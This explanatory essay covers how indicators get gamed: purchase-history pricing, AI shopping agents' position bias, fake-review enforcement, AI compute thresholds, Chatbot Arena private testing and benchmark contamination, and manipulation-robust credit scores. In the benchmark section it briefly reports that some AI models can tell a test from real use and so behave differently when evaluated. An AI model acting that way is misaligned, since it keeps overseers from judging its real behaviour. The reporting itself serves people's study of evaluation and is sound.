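Retailers also judge their customers. They can use purchase history as an indicator of what each person would pay, because someone who has bought a product at a high price is probably willing to pay that much again. The survey *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* gives the example of newspapers and magazines, which may offer different subscription rates depending on what a reader has bought before.

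Acquisti and Varian (2001), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, asked when sellers profit from basing prices on customers' past purchases. In their simplest model, a single seller announces its pricing rules in advance and sticks to them, and customers are rational and each value the product the same over time. They found that such a seller gains nothing by using purchase history.

Suppose 100 shoppers each want one unit of a product now and one next month. Half the shoppers value a unit at £100 and half at £60, and the product costs nothing to make.

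| Prices | What the £100 shoppers do | Seller's revenue over both months |
|---|---|---|
| £60 for everybody | buy twice | £12,000 |
| £100 for everybody | buy twice | £10,000 |
| £100 now; next month £100 for earlier buyers, £60 for others | buy twice, without foreseeing the second price | £13,000 |
| The same | foresee it and wait | £6,000 |
| £80 now; next month £80 for earlier buyers, £60 for others | buy twice, since waiting gains them nothing | £11,000 |

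In the third row, purchase history works as the seller hopes, because everyone who buys at £100 reveals a high valuation. But a £100 shopper who thinks ahead will wait, since buying now gains them nothing in either month and waiting gains them £40 next month. If they all wait, revenue falls to £6,000. To stop them waiting, the seller has to leave them at least £40 better off over the two months, as in the last row, and that costs more than the scheme brings in. The resulting £11,000 is halfway between the revenues from the two single prices. The same is true for any two valuations and any mix of the two types, so the seller can always do at least as well with one of the single prices.

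The scheme can fail even if only a minority of shoppers think ahead. Each £100 shopper who waits pays £60 in total instead of £200. If 8 of the 50 wait, revenue drops to £11,880, which is less than the seller would get by charging everybody £60.

Instead of waiting, a shopper can buy now at £100, then delete the cookies that identify them or open a new account, and return next month as an apparently new customer who pays £60. This is worthwhile whenever the expense and effort together amount to less than the £40 saved. They can also change what they buy, perhaps choosing the basic version first to look like someone on a tight budget. The published version of *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* considers consumers who can protect their privacy.

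These results are theoretical and don't show how many real shoppers plan ahead like this. A retailer could still profit from its customers' purchase histories if most of them don't. Acquisti and Varian also looked at sellers who offer previous customers enhanced services, which give people a reason to let the seller recognise them.

### AI shopping agents

Some shoppers now let software choose for them. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain in November 2026, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) expects similar products to follow within months. It has stressed that consumer law applies to such agents as to any other product. These agents may search and compare products for shoppers, so what they respond to in a listing matters to every seller.

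*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah et al., 2025) estimated how a listing's position and price affected the choices of several AI models. The agents were "headless", meaning they worked without a visible web page. The table converts the study's coefficients into odds. Its first column of figures compares the top position with the study's reference position for otherwise identical listings.

| Model and instructions | Odds of choosing the top listing, relative to the reference position | Change in odds if the price is 10 per cent higher |
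|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ordinary | 7.5 times | −22 per cent |
| GPT-4.1, ignore position | 7.0 times | −22 per cent |
| GPT-4.1, ignore position and prioritise price | 3.2 times | −45 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary | 2.9 times | −20 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ignore position | 2.1 times | −21 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ignore position and prioritise price | no clear difference | −59 per cent |

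For GPT-4.1 under ordinary instructions, moving a product from second place to first was worth as much as cutting its price by about 22 per cent. Instructions to ignore position barely reduced this effect. GPT-4.1's preference declined fairly steadily down the list, whereas Gemini favoured the third and fifth places over the second and fourth. A seller therefore could not count on the same position being equally valuable with every agent.

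Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. But if agents in real shops favour the top of the list, sellers have more reason to game the search ranking. If a seller bought fake reviews to move a product up the list, the product would go on attracting agents after the retailer had deleted the reviews, because its position would still be high. Sellers can also exploit an agent told to concentrate on price, by advertising a low price and adding fees later. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) lists this practice, called drip pricing, among those the CMA is pursuing.

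### Enforcement in America and Britain

The US rule on consumer reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), it prohibits fake reviews, payment for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and reviews by a company's staff that don't disclose the connection. It also covers supposedly independent review sites that a seller controls, the suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers or likes. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

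A seller who makes $20 from a fake review would lose money on average if the chance of a full penalty were greater than about 1 in 2,650. Enforcement began slowly, however. By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave, and had sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies (DLA Piper, 2025). The Facebook groups that He and colleagues followed in 2020 carried about 13,000 requests a day.

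Two larger cases followed in 2026. In April the FTC accused TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and offering customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment but suspends the rest once the company and its two principals have paid $750,000, because they could not afford more. It also bans them from buying reviews that are required to be positive or negative. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home repair business that, according to the complaint, had many five-star reviews but no technicians. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* notes that they are seeking civil penalties under the rule. Neither case directly affects the small Chinese exporters who dominated the Amazon sample, and American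 authorities would find it harder to collect a penalty from them.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide, without going to court, whether a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its global turnover. Since April 2025 the Act has automatically treated fake reviews, undisclosed paid reviews and misleading star ratings as unfair. The CMA checked more than 100 publishers of reviews and sent advisory letters to 54 firms, 90 per cent of which made changes, according to the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*. It had also secured undertakings from Amazon and Google to improve how they find and remove fake reviews.

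In March 2026 the CMA opened investigations into five companies. It is investigating whether the funeral company Dignity got its staff to write positive reviews, and whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. The other three companies collect or display ratings. The CMA is examining whether Autotrader and the review service Feefo left one-star reviews out of the published ratings, and whether Just Eat's system inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers.

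All five investigations were still open in October 2026, and the CMA had not decided whether any of the companies had broken the law. It had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines under its new powers since April, but these were in other cases. Where Cochrane names the company fined, the fine was for how it presented prices.

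## AI developers, compute thresholds and benchmarks

A regulator that doubts a star rating can check the reviews behind it, but a government worried that an AI model might help somebody build a biological weapon wants a warning before anyone uses the model. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states therefore chose training compute as an indicator. This is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and it is available from the first day of training. Once the model exists, buyers and journalists mostly judge it by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and by public leaderboards. Developers can influence benchmark scores and leaderboard rankings much more easily than training compute.

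### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can work out a model's training compute in advance:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds of training

Suppose a company has 25,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), and uses 40 per cent of their capacity. Together they do 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach a total of 10²⁶ in about 116 days. Renting the chips for that long at $2 an hour each would cost about $139 million.

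The company could under-report its training compute, but the data centre's owner and the electricity supplier would have records that contradict it. It could also use less compute, but that would normally produce a weaker model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. It estimates that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points if the developer changes nothing else, which is roughly two-thirds of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

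California's law is unusually explicit in calling for this kind of indicator. It directs officials to review its definitions every year and to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

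California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its compute threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified one, according to National Law Review. A developer that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law largely lets the company decide what the framework contains.

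Legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025). The test includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't get under the threshold by splitting itself up, as some Spanish firms did to avoid auditors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses $500 million. Developers above that figure will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

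### Drift without gaming

An indicator can lose its connection to the goal even if nobody is trying to avoid the rule. This is drift, and compute thresholds are badly exposed to it because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. Ho and colleagues describe the relationship as

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimate that k is 0.168 and that b rises by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability then falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. British monetary targets had a similar weakness, since a limit on money restrains spending only if velocity holds still.

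The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It depends on k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from just three families of Meta's Llama models.

| Models used to estimate k | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10²⁶ capability needs only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5-fold | 17 months |
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 20 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 9 months |
| All three | 6-fold | 15 months |

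The full range of estimates runs from no fall in the compute needed for a given capability to a 50-fold fall each year. To keep covering the capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, a legislature might therefore need a threshold anywhere between 4 × 10²² and 10²⁶ operations in two years. The capability scale is also based on benchmark scores, so if developers have gamed the benchmarks, some of the apparent progress in algorithms isn't real.

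There is now direct evidence that some frontier models take less compute to train than California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below that figure, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. The totals include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

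Anthropic would be a frontier developer under SB 53 if it had trained even one model above the law's compute threshold, and a commenter in the same discussion guesses that its largest models are above it. But the law requires a transparency report only for models above the threshold, so a company could apparently release a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations without having to publish one.

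A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad. The law firm Orrick warns in its guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that better chips and continued investment could push more models above such a threshold, including those of developers far from the frontier. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, similarly warns that a federal bill Anthropic drafted, which sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, would eventually cover much smaller startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). At the prices in the example above, a training run of that size costs about $14 million.

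Sacks also said the leading models used around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported this two days before Kaplan's disclosure. Most of the year's Claude models used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its goal, which the laws tend to leave unclear. A threshold meant to cover every model above some level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the few richest developers has to rise with their spending. In California the Department of Technology can recommend a change each year, but only the legislature can make it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

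### Has anyone trained less to avoid a threshold?

No published evidence shows a developer choosing its compute to stay below a legal threshold. Deliberate avoidance would put models just under 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's figures don't fit that pattern, since Anthropic stated that many of its models used "considerably less". Better algorithms and the cost of computing are enough to explain the lower compute use.

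The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, though, because such evidence would be hard to find. Economists detected bunching in Pakistan and Spain using the records of thousands of taxpayers. There are far fewer large AI models, and developers seldom publish their compute. The LessWrong commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that one generation of Claude took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and lowered his estimate after the disclosure. Outsiders whose estimates can be off by a factor of three or four cannot tell whether a model's compute was just below a threshold.

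The largest AI developers would have to give up much more capability to evade a compute threshold than those whose training runs are just above it. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, cutting a run from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ operations would sacrifice 0.39 points of capability, or about eight months of progress at the frontier. Cutting one from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 0.99 × 10²⁶ would sacrifice about 0.02 points, or less than two weeks of progress.

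A developer might also shift work outside the count through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates because the compute in the final training run doesn't reflect all the computing behind such a model. A developer can change its total by switching number formats as well, because SB 53 counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although a typical chip does about twice as many 8-bit operations in an hour. Engineers have ordinary reasons for distilling models and switching formats, so an inspector would find it difficult to prove that a developer meant to game the count.

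For now, most developers have little to gain from avoiding a law that mainly makes them publish documents. That may change, as it did for European car makers, who gamed their fuel test far more once taxes and fines depended on it. In November 2026 California released its next steps on what the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls "mandatory safety standards and oversight".

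### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The evidence of gaming is much better for leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site converts these votes into a score for each model using a method like that for chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the time. High rankings bring publicity, and developers announce them.

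In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the Arena let some developers test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 private models on the main board in early 2025. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers had an interest in the result because they worked for Cohere, which competed on the leaderboard and believed the Arena was showing its models too rarely.

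Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Say that each has a true score of 1,200, and that the limited number of votes gives each measured score a standard error of 10 points. Then

expected published score = 1,200 + 10 × e(N)

where e(N) is the average of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

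| Variants tested | e(N) | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1,222 |

The developer has selected for luck, without improving anything or reporting a false score. This is a deliberate use of the regressional mechanism. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten variants, and collecting four times as many votes would halve that benefit.

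Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both former candidates for release. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

### The operators' reply

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the scores of the identical copies agree within their margins of error. That is correct, and if each score had a standard error of 10 points, two identical models would differ by about 11 points on average. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can exploit differences within the margin of error by publishing the higher score.

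The operators have a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported the result of a simulation both as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and as a gain of about 50 points from 20. By the formula above, the first requires a spread of 65 points between variants and the second a spread of 27, so the two figures are inconsistent. LMArena also objects that the spread was arbitrary. Its own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the formula if the standard error is about 5.

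LMArena also argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. This is partly true. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of ten variants will then score about 22 points above their average, and about half of that lead will be real.

Finally, the operators note that votes cast after release gradually remove the effect of luck. If the old votes still count, an 11-point bonus from 3,000 votes shrinks to 5.5 after another 3,000. By then, however, the model has already launched with the higher score, much as Amazon sellers had made their sales before the retailer deleted the fake reviews. Eleven points can also affect a model's rank when four competitors are within 17 points of each other.

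The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena says that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine models. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was more concerned about incentives. After LMArena's first reply, he complained that it had skipped over the selection of the best score, a practice that encourages developers to game the system and hides how their other variants performed.

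Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena promised a milder measure. It will label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel before release. This threshold creates a small notch, because a developer that tests exactly ten models avoids the label and still gets about three-quarters of the score inflation it would get from testing 27.

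### Practising for the test

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data from the Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30 per cent. To test how much this data helps, they trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the data's share of the training mixture from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but gains on other tasks were limited.

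LMArena replied that the experiment showed nothing about votes from people, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts marked by an AI model. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena. That argument is risky because a correlation across models that nobody trained for ArenaHard may not hold once somebody does, which is the problem described by the Goodhart quotation that opens their paper. The experiment is good evidence that practice raises the score on a test of this style, but it remains unclear how far practice would raise the Arena score.

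The questions in fixed benchmarks can also end up in training data by accident. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in public software, and developers routinely quoted their scores on it. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), OpenAI stopped doing so in February 2026. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct answers. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Scores were therefore unreliable, since the flawed tests lowered them and memorised answers raised them.

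Some models can also tell a test from real use, so their behaviour in a test is a weaker guide to what they will do afterwards. The research organisation METR considers measurement increasingly difficult in general. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

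### Keeping the threshold or replacing it

The weakness of benchmarks is a fairly strong argument for keeping compute thresholds. A government can't run a capability test on a model that doesn't exist yet, and a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous skill may be able to get one. A compute threshold can work as a first filter without measuring danger, because it only has to pick out the developers that officials should examine more closely. Anthropic's draft bill works roughly this way, using a compute threshold to define frontier models. The government could then block a release if it found a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). After disclosing how little compute most Claude models had used, Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

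Critics can answer that a filter is useful only if it catches dangerous models, and that after a few years of sixfold gains it might miss many. These errors would also be hard to notice, because nobody has to examine the models below the threshold. To check how well the threshold still works, regulators could test a few randomly chosen models below it each year, much as tax authorities conduct random audits.

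Alternatives to compute thresholds have their own weaknesses. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that drops compute and covers any company that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Such a rule applies to the company, so it would still cover a model that needed little compute. But it would miss a small developer with a dangerous model, and accountants have some freedom in assigning costs to models.

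Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it would avoid much of the drift. However, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't capture the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer at the limit could keep its loss constant and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. These measures are closer to what governments worry about, but the company has to supply the figures. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check them.

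*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, still treats the question of which companies to cover as open. On the present evidence, the European design looks sturdier than the Californian one. Both use a compute threshold that will go out of date, but the European Commission can also cover a model below the threshold if it has concerns about it, while California has to wait for the legislature to act.

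## Borrowers and lending scores

A legislature that updates a compute threshold corrects it after it has gone out of date, but a lender can try to correct a score in advance by predicting how applicants will respond and allowing for it. The lender's goal is to lend to people who will repay. Its indicator is a score calculated from facts about each applicant, such as income, past bills or, in some countries, phone use. Applicants who know the formula can alter those facts.

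Almost fifty years after the Sydney conference, Goodhart helped work out the mathematics of such a correction. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) imagine a statistician who fits a scoring formula to data on past applicants and then publishes the formula. The past data are clean because those applicants had nothing to gain by altering them. Future applicants can benefit from altering their data, and the statistician knows exactly what doing so costs them.

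### The best response to a published score

In the simplest case the score depends on one fact about the applicant, x, which statisticians call a covariate:

score = intercept + slope × x

An applicant can report x + a instead of the true x, at a cost of (c/2) × a². Because the cost depends on the square of the shift, a small exaggeration is cheap and each further step costs more than the last. If a point of score is worth one unit of cost to the applicant, then

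net gain = slope × a − (c/2) × a²

Each extra unit of shift adds the slope to the score and c × a to the cost. The applicant stops where the two are equal, which gives

best shift = slope / c

inflation of the score = slope² / c

applicant's cost = slope² / 2c

With a slope of 0.6 and c = 2, the applicant shifts x by 0.3, gains 0.18 points and spends 0.09. Doubling the slope would quadruple the inflation. If the slope is negative, applicants lower x and inflate the score by the same amount. With several covariates, the inflation from each adds up.

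The best shift doesn't depend on x, so every applicant's score is too high by the same 0.18 and their order is unchanged. The statistician can restore accuracy by lowering the intercept by 0.18. For example, if the original intercept was 1, an applicant with a true x of 5 has an accurate score of 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. They report 5.3, and the corrected formula gives 0.82 + 0.6 × 5.3, which is also 4.

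Each applicant still spends 0.09, though, to get the score they would have had if nobody had altered anything. No applicant gains by stopping alone, because an honest applicant would save 0.09 but lose 0.18. Hennessy and Goodhart call this an inefficient equilibrium because the manipulation continues even though it is futile. The correction also makes the score wrong for anyone who refuses on principle to exaggerate.

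### When the slope has to fall

For financial accounts, Hennessy and Goodhart think it may be more realistic for the cost to depend on the size of the shift relative to the true value. A firm with sales of £1 million can add £10,000 without anyone noticing, but a firm with sales of £20,000 can't. They use the cost (c/2) × (a/x)² × x, which makes the best shift proportional to x:

best shift = (slope / c) × x

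With the same slope and c as before, every firm now overstates x by 30 per cent. A firm with a true x of 1 gets 0.78 points for it instead of 0.6, while a firm with a true x of 10 gets 7.8 instead of 6. No single change to the intercept can correct an error of 0.18 for one firm and 1.8 for the other, so the statistician has to lower the slope. The new slope, b, must give each firm 0.6 points for each unit of true x after it has responded:

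b × (1 + b/2) = 0.6

The solution is a slope of about 0.483. With this gentler slope, firms overstate x by 24 per cent, so the larger firm reports 12.4 and gets 6 points. Its spending on manipulation falls from 0.90 to 0.58, whereas lowering the intercept in the first case did not reduce anyone's spending.

Hennessy and Goodhart note that such an equation may have two solutions or none. There can be none when a covariate, such as debt, counts against the applicant. Suppose the accurate deduction, estimated from clean data, is 0.6 points per unit of debt, again with c = 2. If the lender publishes a deduction of 1 point, applicants hide half their debt and in effect lose 0.5 points per unit. If the lender publishes a deduction of 1.5 points, they hide three-quarters and lose only 0.375. The effective deduction cannot exceed 0.5, so no published deduction can produce the accurate 0.6.

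Both corrections follow from a more general procedure. For each candidate formula, the statistician works out how past applicants would have altered their data if they had faced it, then measures how well the formula predicts outcomes from the altered data. The statistician publishes the formula that predicts best. This applies to scores Lucas's advice to model people's reaction to a policy before adopting it.

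### Why smaller slopes help

Many statisticians already shrink their slopes for a different reason. A formula fitted to limited data picks up coincidences that won't recur, and large slopes make this worse. Penalised regression therefore minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for large slopes. In ridge regression the penalty depends on the sum of the squared slopes, and in lasso regression on the sum of their absolute values. The lasso also sets some slopes to exactly zero, which removes those covariates.

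Shrinking slopes reduces manipulation as a side effect. When costs are quadratic and the same for every covariate, total inflation is the sum of the squared slopes divided by c, so a ridge penalty penalizes inflation directly. Cutting the slope from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces inflation from 0.18 to 0.125 and each applicant's spending from 0.09 to 0.0625. The lasso corresponds to an extreme case in which alterations are almost free up to a limit and prohibitively expensive beyond it. Everyone then shifts each covariate in the formula to the limit, so inflation depends on the slope rather than its square.

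A statistician who cares only about accuracy will shrink the slopes less than is best for society. Suppose a slope of 0.6 gives the lowest prediction error, and the error rises by twice the square of the distance from 0.6. Moving to 0.53 would add about 0.01 to the error and save each applicant about 0.02 in manipulation costs. If the two count equally, society gains. But the statistician has no reason to move, because lowering the intercept has already kept the manipulation from affecting accuracy, and applicants bear the remaining cost. Hennessy and Goodhart prove this for ridge regression in general. Raising the penalty slightly above its most accurate level barely reduces accuracy but still saves applicants money.

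Averaging two formulas also reduces the waste. If one formula has a slope of 0.6 on savings and another a slope of 0.6 on income, the average has a slope of 0.3 on each. An applicant then spends 0.0225 on altering each figure, or 0.045 in total, half the cost under either formula alone. This gives some mathematical support to Manheim's advice to use several measures, as long as each one is costly to fake separately.

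### Measuring manipulation costs in Nairobi

Lenders don't know their applicants' manipulation costs, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, found a way to estimate them. They then ran what was, to their knowledge, the first test of a corrected score on people with money at stake.

Björkegren and colleagues worked in Kenya, where lenders calculate credit scores from data that apps collect on how applicants use their phones. In 2018 about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Applicants had a reason to study the formulas. The researchers cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's methods and then took $30,000 in a day.

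Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to what it inferred about them from their phone use. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and surveyed them about their income and other characteristics. The app recorded more than 1,000 facts about each person's calls, texts, battery, location and use of other apps, though not what anyone said or wrote.

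In some weeks participants got a flat payment, which showed how they behaved without incentives. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to a limit. In the model, behaviour shifts by the payment per action divided by c, so the researchers could estimate c from the size of the shift. The last column of the table shows the responses implied by their estimates.

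| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week if each one pays 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The pattern makes sense, because texts are cheaper than calls and getting others to call you takes more effort than calling them. The individual figures are rough. In a simpler analysis, each cent paid per text increased the number of texts by about 25, with a standard error of 16. The evidence that people responded to the payments at all is much stronger, because it combines many behaviours.

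People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Somebody at the 90th percentile of this ability found it about twice as easy as somebody at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9 per cent easier on average, so most of the variation came from differences the researchers could not observe.

### Hidden and disclosed formulas

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned people to an ordinary lasso formula or to a "strategy-robust" one, fitted to the behaviour they expected once people responded. Some participants learned only which characteristic the app was trying to detect. Others also saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. Each formula used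 at most three behaviours so that people could read it on a small screen.

The ordinary formula for finding high earners added 0.63 shillings for each call a person made and 0.07 for each text they received, and deducted 0.40 for each text they sent. The strategy-robust formula kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.54 shillings, but cut the deduction for sending texts to 0.11. It ignored the total number of texts received and deducted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening, a count the researchers had estimated was harder to manipulate.

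They judged each formula by its typical error, the root mean squared difference between what it paid people and what they should have received given their true characteristics. The table combines the results for eight characteristics.

| Typical error in the weekly payment | Ordinary formula | Strategy-robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from weeks without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
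| Forecast for a disclosed formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula increased its error by 23 per cent. Switching to the strategy-robust formula and disclosing that instead would give an error only 9 per cent higher than that of the hidden ordinary formula. When both formulas were disclosed, the strategy-robust one had an 11 per cent lower error than the ordinary one, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). When both were hidden, its error was about 2 per cent lower, which could well be due to chance.

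These results suggest that an authority with a secret score could publish a corrected one and lose less accuracy than it might fear. They also show that participants needed to see the formula to game it effectively. When it was hidden, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that lowered the payment. People trying to look rich, for example, seem to have sent more texts. When the formula was visible, 75 per cent went in the direction that raised it, although few of the individual estimates were statistically significant.

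The advantage of the strategy-robust formula is less certain for any single characteristic. For income, its error when disclosed was $3.48, compared with $3.68 for the ordinary formula, but with fewer than 100 weekly observations for each formula, that gap could easily arise by chance. The incentives were also small, since ten extra calls earned about 6 cents under the ordinary formula. Some of the other characteristics were about phone use, such as how many texts a person had sent in their first week. A formula for predicting those has to rely on behaviours that are easy to fake, which probably helps to explain why the gap was larger when the researchers combined all eight characteristics.

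Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also chose the characteristics partly because the two formulas differed enough to compare, a criterion that was not in their original plan. They acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that this favours cases that are sensitive to manipulation, so the average gain may be smaller elsewhere. Neither formula predicted income well. Phone behaviour accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, perhaps because the participants were fairly alike and the app observed them only briefly.

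The researchers' model correctly predicted that disclosure would hurt the ordinary formula more than the strategy-robust one, but it overestimated the difference. It forecast an error of $7.78 for the ordinary formula, and the actual error was $4.64. Its forecast for the strategy-robust formula was only 11 cents too low. A lender that relied on the model would have been right to switch formulas but would have expected too large a gain.

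### Cut-offs and self-defeating predictions

The Kenyan participants earned a little more for every extra point, but a lender often has to either approve or reject an application. Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied such decisions in *Strategic Classification* (2016), which gave its name to a branch of computer science. Classification means sorting cases into groups, and it becomes strategic when people can spend money or effort to look as though they belong in another group.

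Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true x is at least 5. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising the reported x by a costs a², so nobody will raise it by more than 1. If the lender sets the cut-off at 5, everyone between 4 and 5 reports exactly 5 and gets a loan, and the lender sees bunching similar to that found in tax returns. If it sets the cut-off at 6, people between 5 and 6 raise their reported x to 6 and people below 5 give up, so the lender approves the right applicants. But somebody with a true x of 5.2 has to spend 0.64 on manipulation to get a loan they already qualified for, while somebody with 6.5 pays nothing.

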